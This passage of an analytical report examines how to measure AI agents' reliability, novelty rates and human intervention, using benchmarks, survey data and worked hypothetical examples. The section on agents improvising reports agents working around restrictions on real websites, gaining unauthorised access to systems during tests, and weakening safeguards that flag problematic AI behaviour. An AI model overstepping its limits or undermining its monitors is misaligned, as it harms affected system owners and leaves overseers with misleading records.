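The five best of 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. When they had to be consistently right across repeated attempts and the variants in a family, they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Each of the five could get at least one right answer in four attempts for every family. Across all 18 models, the gap between being right at least once and being right every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

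The drop from about 97% to 86% is roughly what chance would produce, since four independent attempts with a 97% chance each would all succeed 88.5% of the time. If a few families had been impossible for these models and the rest trivial, the consistent score would have stayed close to 97%. The best models' remaining errors therefore look more like occasional slips than gaps in ability. Those errors could still include a variant that a model always gets wrong, because one right answer elsewhere in the family is enough for the more lenient score.

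About 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than with text. This is a known weakness, so it would cause errors on familiar cases too. An agent that misreads one scanned invoice in 50 will keep doing so even if every invoice has the same layout.

These were single questions with no tools. Kelly and colleagues chose them so that the results would reflect the models and not the surrounding software. An agent's task can involve dozens of such judgements, and small error rates compound. But an agent can also look again or run a check, which a model answering one question may not get to do, so we can't calculate an agent's failure rate from these scores.

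### Changing the task on purpose

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of stability that a test should measure. Sampling stability is how consistent a model's choices are when it gets the same prompt repeatedly. Perturbation stability is how consistent they are across versions of the prompt that differ only in seemingly irrelevant details. Researchers need to measure the first to interpret the second. If an agent fails after somebody rewords a request, the new wording may be the cause, or the agent might have failed on that attempt anyway.

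An experiment that adds an exception works in the same way. Suppose an agent processes 200 test invoices twice, once normally and once with an unannounced security warning on the payment screen. These invented results show how to separate the effect of the warning from chance:

| | Succeeds with the warning | Fails with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds without it | 170 | 20 |
| Fails without it | 4 | 6 |

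The success rate falls from 95% to 87% when the warning appears. Four invoices succeeded only with the warning, but it is very unlikely to have helped, so they show how much results vary by chance. About four of the 20 invoices that failed only with the warning are probably due to chance too, which leaves 16 failures caused by the warning, or 8% of invoices.

This 8% is the extra risk of failure when a warning appears. If real warnings appear on one invoice in 1,000, they would add about eight failures per 100,000 invoices, but they would add 8,000 if the payment company started putting the warning on every invoice. The experiment can't show how often warnings will appear, but it can identify the weakness before it causes failures in a live system.

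The pop-up at the imaginary software company was an accidental version of this experiment. It's weaker evidence than a planned experiment because the two scaffolds differed in many ways besides how they read pages. When both used GPT-4o, the scaffold that had more trouble with the pop-up still completed more tasks overall, 8.6% against 4.0%. An agent's ability to get past one obstacle is therefore a poor predictor of whether it can do the whole job.

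The research organisation METR has also rated how messy its tasks are. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) scores them on 16 features, including whether the environment changes during the task, whether mistakes are irreversible and whether the situation is novel. The average score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. Agents did worse on the messier tasks than the tasks' length would predict. Novelty is only one of the 16 features, though, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a task involves a novel situation.

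METR mainly measures agents by the length of task they can complete, in human working time. This measure works less well for freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less successful on Remote Labor Index projects that take professionals longer. Agents could finish some digital art and programming in minutes that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or test a game in real time. For planning, the kind of work may therefore matter more than how long it takes a person.

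### Whether benchmarks understate or overstate novelty

Benchmark designers have good reasons to remove the kinds of problems that cause breakdowns in real work. Xu and colleagues wanted each task to be clear enough that a person could do it without asking for further instructions, although that person might need to ask colleagues for information. They say their tasks are mostly on the simpler side because a program has to check them. They also drew the tasks mainly from their own knowledge of such jobs, so the tasks probably contain few surprises that the designers couldn't imagine.

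The Remote Labor Index uses real projects, but the organisers cleaned them up. They collected 550 from freelancers and kept fewer than half. They excluded work that requires talking to the client or working in a team, and when a project had missing files or unclear instructions, they asked the freelancer to supply what was needed. An agent working for a real client would have to notice such gaps itself. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on the Remote Labor Index and two other benchmarks, GDPval and APEX-Agents, to go with real usefulness, but they argue that the tasks in all three are too self-contained for high scores to imply that agents could do whole jobs.

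Mazeika and colleagues took 207 of their projects from the main categories on a freelance platform and found the other 33 by searching for rarer kinds of digital work. Comparing agents' success on the two groups would test fairly directly whether agents do worse on rarer work. With only 33 projects in the second group, however, a success rate of 40% would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, so the comparison could detect only a large difference.

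Selection can also make failures look too common. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, rejected any question that a leading AI model could answer, so low scores at its launch were partly a result of this rule (University of Sydney, 2026). Kelly and colleagues used a milder filter for their easy questions. They tried each original question four times on each of five models and kept it only if at least one of the 20 attempts failed.

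Even the milder filter can have a large effect. Suppose that, for every model, 90% of candidate questions have an error rate of 0.1% and the other 10% have an error rate of 10%, so the average is 1.1%. An easy question has a 2% chance of producing at least one error in 20 attempts and a hard one has an 88% chance, so 83% of the questions that pass the filter are hard. The average error rate for the questions that pass is 8.3%, almost eight times the rate for all candidates. The real effect on the best models' scores is probably smaller, because the newest models may not share the weaknesses of the models used to filter the questions.

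Questions that models fail aren't necessarily novel, either. Kelly and colleagues deliberately looked for elementary tasks, and counting mugs is a familiar one. Filtering for questions that models fail overstates how often models fail easy questions in general, but it can overstate novelty only if someone assumes that every failed question was new.

Agents can also be given a benchmark's tasks before they are tested on them. In December 2025, the organisers of the Princeton leaderboard removed the results of one τ-bench agent because its file of worked examples contained tasks from the test. Its scores therefore couldn't show how it would handle requests it hadn't seen. The Remote Labor Index reduces this risk by keeping most of its projects private, but the public then can't check how unusual those projects are.

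Removing tasks that agents have mastered, by contrast, lowers the average score. Hong, Burnham and Bye dropped a basic chart-making task from their set because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The 65% average therefore covers only work that agents still can't do well enough. If Epoch keeps removing such tasks, the average could stay at 65% for years while agents take over more of its routine work.

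## Human intervention in AI agents at work

Unlike in a benchmark, the people using an agent at work choose its tasks and can step in whenever they like. Several companies and research groups have counted how often people step in. They count planned approvals, answers to questions, changes of mind and rescues together, and none of them sorts interventions by whether the situation was new to the agent.

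### Pauses that designers build in

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 development teams between April and November 2025. Of 306 valid survey responses, 86 concerned agents in production or pilot use. Among the 60 of these respondents who reported how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 68% said at most ten and 47% said fewer than five.

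Teams limited the agents' steps on purpose, so these numbers don't show how far an agent gets before it breaks down. One agent suggests repairs to a live computer system, and an engineer has to decide whether to carry out each one, even if every suggestion is right. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had also laid out the agent's sequence of tasks in advance.

Suppose an agent breaks down on 1% of its steps and pauses for approval after every ten steps. In 1,000 steps, it pauses 100 times but breaks down only about ten times. If the team lets it run for 20 steps at a time, the number of pauses halves, even though the agent hasn't improved.

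The 68% is based on 60 answers, so it has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Pan and colleagues also recruited respondents through conferences, an online course and their own networks, and they don't present the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The agents ran on models from 2025, so teams may allow more steps now.

In interviews, seven teams said they couldn't test their agents on enough of the cases the agents would meet, so they relied on experts to review the output while they built test sets. This is the study's closest evidence on novel cases, since a team that can't list the likely cases can't know which ones will be new. Five teams reported more errors as tasks became more complex, and five had to limit their agents because of security or compliance rules in older systems.

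New models caused problems too. One team kept an old model running because its agent depended on that model's particular behaviour and could break with a newer one. An agent can fail this way on work it has done many times, as software robots did when websites were updated.

### Interruptions and questions in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records from late 2025 and early 2026. They come from Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and from the service that connects its models to other companies' software. For Claude Code, the unit of analysis is a *turn*, which starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

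Users who had completed about ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%. The share of tasks with an interruption must be higher, because many tasks take several turns. At 9% per turn, a task with eight turns has a 53% chance of at least one interruption, assuming interruptions are independent.

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, in a sample of 500,000 sessions. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest. Anthropic also had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by reason. These were the most common:

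| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical context it lacked | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
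| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

At least 19% of the interruptions were not breakdowns, because the user had enough help, wanted to take over the next step or had changed the requirements. Novel cases are most likely to be among the 32% in which the user supplied missing context or corrections. If that share also holds for experienced users, they interrupted about 2.9% of turns for this reason. Some of those turns will have involved novel cases, but in others the user may just have been repeating an instruction Claude had overlooked.

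How often Claude stops on its own is no better as a measure of novelty, because it also stops for routine reasons, such as to offer a choice between two designs or because a password is missing. Anthropic also warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to ask at the right moment. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the conversations, so they couldn't check by hand how Claude had classified them.

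### The same work under different permissions

Claude Code's default settings require the user to approve every action, but users can turn this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it take every action without asking in about 20% of their sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often.

Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. New users can refuse a bad action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would raise their interruption rate even if they supervised as new users do.

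In this invented example, an agent does the same 100 turns of work for three people and makes the same six mistakes each time.

| How the person supervises | Mistakes refused in advance | Mistakes interrupted | Mistakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every action | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Allows every action but watches | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Allows every action and does other work | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The most careful person and the least careful one both have an interruption rate of 0%. If approvals count as interventions, the careful person's rate could be as high as 100%. California's disengagement reports had a similar weakness, because a nervous test driver and a trusting one could produce different rates in the same car.

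The average number of interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025. Growing trust alone could explain this drop, but the success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled over the same months, which would be surprising if people had only stopped paying attention. Better models or a better product therefore probably caused at least part of the drop.

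Human involvement is a poor measure of how difficult a task is for an AI agent. Anthropic sampled 998,481 *tool calls*, which are single actions such as running a program or sending a message, from other companies' software. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% of those on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. The figure is probably lower for complex tasks because people can't approve every step of a very long task, not because agents have less trouble with them. Both percentages may be too high, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

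### Direction and breakdown at Google DeepMind

AI generated 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and later 75%, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Developers then review the code. These percentages don't measure how often people intervene, because AI could generate most of the new code even if a person had to guide every change.

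In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that some parts of AI research are becoming automated while people remain involved.

The 88% includes cases where a person directed the agent as well as cases where the agent failed. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to record a program's memory use every minute, sees the result and decides that every ten seconds would be better. The agent did exactly what it was asked to do, but the researcher's change would still count towards the 88%, as would a repair if the agent's code had crashed the program.

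The breakdown rate could therefore be far below 88%. It could also be higher if some of the other 12% of changes contain unnoticed mistakes. Even a flawless agent might not reduce the 88% figure much, because the company may want its researchers to decide what the code should do. In a simpler case, an employee at the manufacturer in Strong and Miller's study chose the shipping week for every order.

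### Customer service and abandoned cases

A customer who gets a poor answer from an agent can leave without the company ever learning that the agent failed. External customers were the main users of 40% of the agents surveyed by Pan and colleagues. Teams often restricted these agents to fixed sequences of actions and required a person's approval at critical steps. Neither this study nor Anthropic's reports the share of customer service cases that agents resolve or escalate.

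To interpret a published resolution rate, one has to know what happened to customers who left without saying anything. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 chats with these results:

| Outcome | Chats |
|---|---|
| The customer confirms that the problem is solved | 550 |
| The agent hands the chat to an employee | 200 |
| The customer leaves without saying | 250 |

The company's resolution rate is 80% if it counts every chat that didn't reach an employee as resolved, but 55% if it counts only confirmed solutions. Suppose it then contacts the 250 silent customers and finds that 100 had got what they needed and 150 had given up. The true rate is 65%, and the 150 abandoned chats are silent failures.

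Abandoned cases can even raise the company's resolution rate. If 60 of those 150 customers try again the next day, the system may open 60 new cases. If they all give up again, the company can report 860 resolved cases out of 1,060, or 81%, which is a percentage point higher even though the agent has solved no additional problems.

The company could instead count a case as resolved only if the customer doesn't return with the same problem within, say, a week. This would catch the 60 repeat visits but not the 90 customers who gave up for good.

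The escalation rate can overstate how often agents meet novel cases, because some customers ask for a person before the agent has tried anything, and company policy may require an employee to approve large refunds. These are familiar cases that the agent might have handled well. A company can also reduce escalations by making it harder to reach an employee, which will probably cause more customers to give up. People with unusual problems may be especially likely to give up if the agent keeps giving them a standard answer that doesn't fit.

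### When an agent improvises

A software robot that can't find a field usually stops or processes the case wrongly. An agent can also look for another way to finish. This helps when, for example, it finds an order number in an unexpected field, but the agent may also do something nobody wanted. In either case it doesn't ask for help, so the obstacle never appears in a count of interventions.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The cases came from tests and the company's own use, so they don't show how often agents do this in ordinary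 offices.

Companies may have to search their records to find such failures. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes an earlier review, in July, of more than 141,000 cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The connection was an ordinary human mistake, so the failures aren't necessarily evidence of an unusual situation.

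An agent can also interfere with its own monitoring. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that two of its internal programming agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. If a company counts interventions by counting such flags, an agent that weakens the safeguards could make its own count misleadingly low.

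Agents often stop at obstacles, as Claude Code's requests for passwords and access show. But those requests don't show how often an agent got past an obstacle without asking. Suppose an agent lacks the access it needs on 100 tasks. It asks for help on 80, finds a permitted alternative on 15 and gets around a restriction on five. A count of requests would include the 80 but miss the 15 obstacles the agent handled well and the five cases where it got around a restriction, which matter most.

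Two teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues looked for silent failures by having a language model rate its confidence in each of the agent's answers. Experts then checked the answers with low ratings and a random sample of those with high ratings. Suppose 850 of 1,000 answers get high ratings. If experts check 85 of these and find two wrong, about 20 of the 850 are probably wrong. The sample is small, though, so the true number could plausibly be from two to 70.

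Such checks work only if the expert can recognise a mistake. One of the two teams builds an agent for insurance approvals, where some mistakes become apparent only later, as financial losses or delays for patients. People can often undo a mistake once they find it. In Anthropic's sample of almost a million tool calls, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, though that is still about 8,000 actions.

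### Which tasks people delegate

People tend to give agents work they expect the agents to do well, so success rates on delegated work don't carry over to other work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) covers how its own research staff use programming agents. An automated classifier judged whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. In the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention.

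An update in November used a revised method to estimate how many tasks agents completed without any intervention. EconoTimes gives these figures:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The other 65% of the longer tasks in October includes tasks that succeeded with help and tasks that failed, so it is not the intervention rate. OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from better agents.

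How often agents succeed without human intervention depends heavily on the type of task. Between August and mid-October, they did so on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models. If a team gave its agents seven of these monitoring tasks for every three coding tasks, they would succeed without intervention on 63% overall. With the proportions reversed, the same agents would succeed on 41%.

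These figures barely cover some kinds of work. High-level planning made up very little of what OpenAI's agents wrote, so their success rates are weak evidence of how well they would plan. Figures from outside AI companies have the same limitation. Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample, and programmers can test an agent's work more easily than most professionals can.

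Suppose an office has 1,000 tasks a month and gives 300 to an agent, which completes 270 without help, a success rate of 90%. Its rate across all 1,000 tasks could be anywhere from 27%, if it would fail on the other 700, to 97%, if it would succeed on all of them. The office's records can't narrow this range. Staff may have kept those 700 tasks because they are full of unusual cases, because mistakes would be expensive or because they enjoy the work.

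Selection can also hide progress. When an agent improves, people may give it harder tasks, so its success rate may stay the same or fall. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem at METR. An earlier METR experiment had found that AI tools made experienced programmers about 20% slower in early 2025. When METR began a new experiment that August, more programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. AI would probably have helped these programmers most, so the researchers think the new experiment's estimate of the speed-up is too low.

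METR has since run a pilot study in which everyone had the same task, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). It randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave each of them eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that trains a model. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight.

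Nobody in this study could hold back tasks they expected an agent to do badly, so the choice of tasks can't explain the difference between the two models. But a single programming task exposes the agent only to the surprises that arise in that task, and the study measured how much working time people saved, not how often they had to step in to help the agent.

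## Estimating novelty before handing a task to AI

An office can estimate how often an agent will meet unfamiliar cases by sampling its own past cases, but not from published figures. At a minute per invoice, one person can sort 1,000 invoices into kinds in about 17 hours. Finding out what the agent does with an unfamiliar invoice is harder and requires a trial.

### Sorting past cases into kinds

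The office first decides what counts as a case and how finely to sort cases. If it plans to have AI only match invoices to purchase orders, matching one invoice is one case, and a dispute that staff settle later isn't counted. The people sorting the invoices need a written reminder that two invoices are the same kind if the same handling works for both. The reminder should include examples of differences that matter, such as a foreign currency, and differences that don't, such as a new logo.

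The sample should consist of consecutive cases, such as every invoice that arrived between March and May, including those that went straight to staff on paper. If a manager instead asks employees to list unusual invoices, they will probably remember the expensive and annoying ones. They may leave out adjustments they make without thinking, like the informal priority orders at the manufacturer Strong and Miller studied. A list of remembered cases also can't show how often unusual cases occur, because it doesn't include the total number of invoices. The old software's exception records are also incomplete, because they leave out silent failures.

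Two people should then label the same cases separately. People seem to agree more when they start from a list of categories. *Development and validation of an instrument to measure and manage organizational process* (Zelt, Recker and colleagues, 2018) describes groups of four experts sorting draft survey questions by topic. Their agreement was measured with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.59 and 0.61 when the experts made up their own categories, and 0.65 and 0.77 when they received a list. The researchers also improved the questions between rounds, so the list may not explain the whole difference. The office's two labellers could agree on a starting list using a separate batch of invoices, then add a category whenever nothing on the list fits.

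Two labellers can agree on almost every case and still get different novelty rates. Suppose they differ on only eight of 1,000 invoices. The first puts all eight into common kinds and finds 12 singletons, while the second gives each of the eight its own kind and finds 20. They agree on 99.2% of invoices, but their novelty rates are 1.2% and 2.0%. They should compare their lists of singletons and report both rates if they can't settle the difference.

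### From the sample to a forecast

The office can plot the number of kinds found so far against the number of invoices read. The slope at the end of the curve is roughly the novelty rate, and the shape can reveal a change in the work. If the sample of 1,000 invoices with 40 kinds were in random order, the first 500 would contain about 32 kinds and the second 500 would add about eight, rarely more than 12. If the second half added 16, the office should find out what changed before it calculates a rate from the whole sample.

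The usual interval around the estimate, about 0.2% to 2.2% for this office, can be misleading when there are fewer rare kinds, and it shrinks to exactly zero if no kind occurred once or twice. Chang, Grabchak and Zhang (2025), in *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator*, suggest an interval based on the Poisson distribution when there are very few such kinds. The office would switch to it if the number of kinds seen once, plus twice the number seen twice, was less than four. With one kind seen once and one seen twice in 1,000 invoices, the interval would run from almost zero to 0.56%.

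The next step is to test the forecast on a later period. The office checks the next 500 invoices against its list of 40 kinds. If the forecast is right, about six will fall outside the list, spread across about five new kinds. Ideally, the labellers work through invoices from both periods shuffled together with the dates hidden, so that they can't become stricter about what counts as new from one period to the next. If the later period contains 20 new kinds, the office shouldn't use the old estimate for planning.

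### Running the system alongside people

Hospitals often run a new AI system on live cases before letting it influence care, in what is called a silent trial or *shadow mode*. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, for example, an AI system analysed chest X-rays, but radiologists and other clinicians couldn't see its output. The main advantage, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, is that the trial uses the real mix of cases, which older data may not reflect. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends validating a model on data from a later period and then running it silently. It suggests counting how often the model encounters "unsupported patients" during the silent run, which is close to measuring a novelty rate.

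An office can do the same by having an employee and the agent each process every invoice. The employee doesn't see the agent's answer, and only the employee's answer takes effect. The agent answers every time and also records whether it would have escalated, so the office can separately score its answers and its decisions about when to escalate.

Such trials have no standard length. Silent evaluations of software that predicts when hospital patients will deteriorate lasted from half a month to ten months, with an average of 4.4 months, according to *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence to predict clinical*. An office can work out the length it needs from its novelty rate. At 1.2%, 1,000 invoices will contain about 12 novel ones. If the agent would have escalated ten of those 12, its true escalation rate could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to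 98%. Measuring a rate of about 80% to within ten percentage points takes roughly 60 novel cases, or 5,000 invoices. Adding artificial novel invoices could speed this up but wouldn't show how often real ones arrive.

Results should be reported separately for common, rare and first-seen kinds of case. In this hypothetical trial of 5,000 invoices, a kind is common if it has at least ten earlier examples, and first-seen if it is missing from the office's original list.

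| | Invoices | Right without help | Escalated | Wrong and not escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common kinds | 4,700 | 4,606 (98%) | 84 | 10 |
| Rare kinds | 240 | 204 (85%) | 26 | 10 |
| First-seen kinds | 60 | 30 (50%) | 18 | 12 |

The agent gets 97% of all invoices right, but that average is a poor guide to how it handles unfamiliar ones. First-seen kinds make up 1.2% of the invoices but 12 of the 32 silent failures. Half of the first-seen invoices gave this agent no trouble, so 0.6% of all invoices are both new and difficult for it. A script with fixed rules might fail on nearly all 60 first-seen invoices, so the office can reuse its novelty rate for another system but has to measure the difficulty again. The rows for common and rare kinds matter too, because kinds the office knows well can be new to the agent.

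Shadow mode works less well for long tasks. If the agent decides to email a supplier, the email isn't sent and nobody replies, so the trial can't show what the agent would have done next. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends following shadow mode with a limited pilot, in which people approve the agent's actions, the agent has few permissions, and staff have already tested a way to carry on without it.

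### How well models know when to escalate

In *selective prediction*, a system can either answer or decline. Its *coverage* is the share of cases it answers, which is different from the coverage of an event log. Its *selective risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who in 1970 worked out when a classifier should decline, given the penalties for errors and for declining.

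To draw a *risk–coverage curve*, the tester ranks cases by the system's confidence, lets it answer only the most confident 10%, then 20%, and so on, and plots the risk at each step. If confidence is informative, the risk starts low and rises with coverage. The curve is flat if confidence is useless, and declining more cases then only creates more work for people.

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares ways of measuring a small model's confidence, using Qwen-7B on school science questions. When confidence was the average probability of the words in an answer, the model got 36.9% wrong among the 80% of questions on which it was most confident. Asking the model to check its own answers cut this to 27.1%. With the error rate limited to 10%, the model could answer 0.9% of the questions using the first method and 46.3% using the second. On a test of common misconceptions,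 though, self-checking cut the error at 80% coverage only from 44.4% to 39.5%, and another score based on word probabilities did better than self-checking. The office therefore has to draw the curve of error against coverage from its own cases.

It also has to compare systems at the same coverage (the share of questions answered), as *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) does, because any system can look accurate by declining everything difficult. Sometimes a system declines more and also gets better. *MuninAI* (2026) reports that when a model worked inside its software for research groups, coverage fell from 84.4% to 62.8% and errors among the model's answers fell from 51.8% to 10.4%. Per 100 questions, wrong answers fell from about 44 to 7 and right answers rose from about 41 to 56. Declining can't add right answers, so the software must also have improved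 the model's work.

Agents are often badly overconfident about whole tasks. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted 77%. Estimates made before starting tended to separate successes from failures better than estimates made in a review afterwards, although the difference wasn't always significant. Asking the agent to look for bugs in the work gave the most realistic estimates.

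In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newer models' average confidence was noticeably closer to their actual success rates. Newer models were also better at giving higher confidence to their successes than to their failures on the customer service tasks of τ-bench, but not on GAIA, a set of more open-ended research tasks. This second ability matters more for escalation, because an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help anyone choose which tasks to check.

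Models also differ in how readily they escalate at a given level of confidence. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave eight models decisions such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, and told them how accurate a simple statistical rule was for guests of that type. They then estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. This threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. An office's escalation rate could therefore change greatly if it switched from one to the other, even if its work stayed the same.

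When the researchers left out the accuracy figure, the models' escalations implied that the models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and type of case. Averages could hide these errors. GPT-5-mini's implied estimate of its own accuracy averaged 80%, close to the true 78%, but for particular types of case it ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

Telling a model what errors and escalations cost can help it decide when to escalate. With these costs and more time to reason, GPT-5-mini made the cheaper choice between acting and escalating 87% of the time, up from 65%. Another model, trained to calculate the cheaper choice explicitly, made it almost 100% of the time. But these models were given the accuracy of predictions for each type of case, and a new kind of invoice has no past results from which to measure it. Without the accuracy figure, the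 trained model made one up, and its score fell to about 84%.

### Deciding before the task or during it

Many studies score failure predictors by *AUROC*, the chance that the predictor rates a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. A predictor can score high just by separating hard tasks from easy ones, even if it uses no information about the attempt in progress.

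*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved the first task nine times and the second once. A predictor that assigns a 10% risk of failure to every attempt at the first task and 90% to every attempt at the second has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 attempts, but it is no better than guessing at which attempts within either task will fail.

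They found the same pattern in much larger sets of repeated attempts. Early in a run, monitors that watched the agent scored only 0.50 to 0.55 when comparing attempts at the same task, but they would need to score about 0.84 to 0.93 for stopping a run early to save resources. By contrast, an earlier study they cite predicted success with an AUROC of 0.841 from the features of a programming task alone, before the agent started. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small agent to state its chance of success and found a similar result. After training, the agent could predict from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it still had trouble distinguishing good attempts from bad ones at the same task.

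This favours sorting cases by kind and deciding which kinds to delegate before the agent starts. The office can then send known difficult kinds to staff without relying on the agent to notice that it is failing. But nobody can list novel kinds in advance. To catch those, the office could let the agent handle only the kinds it has passed in the trial and send every other invoice to a person. This works only if the matching step doesn't force a new kind into an old category.

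Most of these studies measured whether agents recognise tasks they will fail, not whether they recognise new kinds of task. *MuninAI* came closer to measuring the latter, with questions about nonexistent references and missing sources. The models almost always declined to answer, as intended, but the designers had anticipated those situations.

### Cheaper proxies for novelty

A survey takes less work than labelling 1,000 cases. In 1983 Withey, Daft and Cooper combined earlier questionnaires into scales for Perrow's two variables, exceptions and analysability. Zelt and colleagues adapted some of their questions for a survey of 141 people at a global software company. One draft item was whether people expect frequent exceptions while carrying out the process. Answers to the four final questions on variability were consistent with each other, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86, where 1 is perfect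 consistency. Administrative processes such as travel expenses scored much lower on variability than strategic ones such as integrating a company after a merger, as one would expect.

Consistent answers can still be wrong about the process. *Lexical and Sequential Variety in Organizational Processes* (Pentland, Roldan and colleagues, 1996) compared the standard scales with detailed observation in three work units. The units that scored as most routine had more varied sequences of steps than the one that scored as less routine. Pentland's *Grammatical Model of Organizational Routines in a Technical Service Organization* found the reverse in technical support work. The work had many exceptions and few set methods, but most of the 168 customer interactions followed a repetitive pattern.

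Three units are too few to show that the scales usually rank work in the wrong order. More likely, when people answer questions about variety, they think more about the content of their work, such as the customers' problems, than about the steps. Content may be the better guide for automation, since a new sequence of familiar steps can be easy. A survey can therefore help a company choose which processes to sample first, but the company cannot convert a score of 3 or 5 into a novelty rate.

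If the office has an event log, a program can calculate the log's *entropy*, which process researchers use to measure how diverse the cases are, as in *An Experimental Comparison of Alternative Techniques for Event-Log Augmentation* (2025). In its simplest form, entropy is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is each variant's share of the cases. It is zero if every case follows the same variant and grows as cases spread over more variants.

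Entropy is a poor guide to novelty because common variants can raise it as much as rare ones. Suppose one office's 1,000 invoices follow four variants, with 250 each. The entropy is 2 bits and the estimated novelty rate is zero. In a second office, 822 of 1,000 invoices follow one variant and each of the other 178 has its own. The entropy is also about 2 bits, but the estimated novelty rate is 17.8%. Anyone who has the log to calculate entropy can just as easily count the variants that appear only once.

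A newer proxy uses the agent's *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally as it works. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, averaged these over an agent's successful runs on τ-bench tasks and measured how far each step of a new run lay from that average. The largest distance in a run was its risk score. This score predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.551 for the distance between conversation texts and 0.716 for counting steps. For failures in which no tool had returned an error, the activation score's AUROC fell to 0.624.

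Text distance also performed very differently depending on which model played the customer. Its AUROC was 0.805 with GPT-4o and 0.547 with another model, while the score from activations barely changed.

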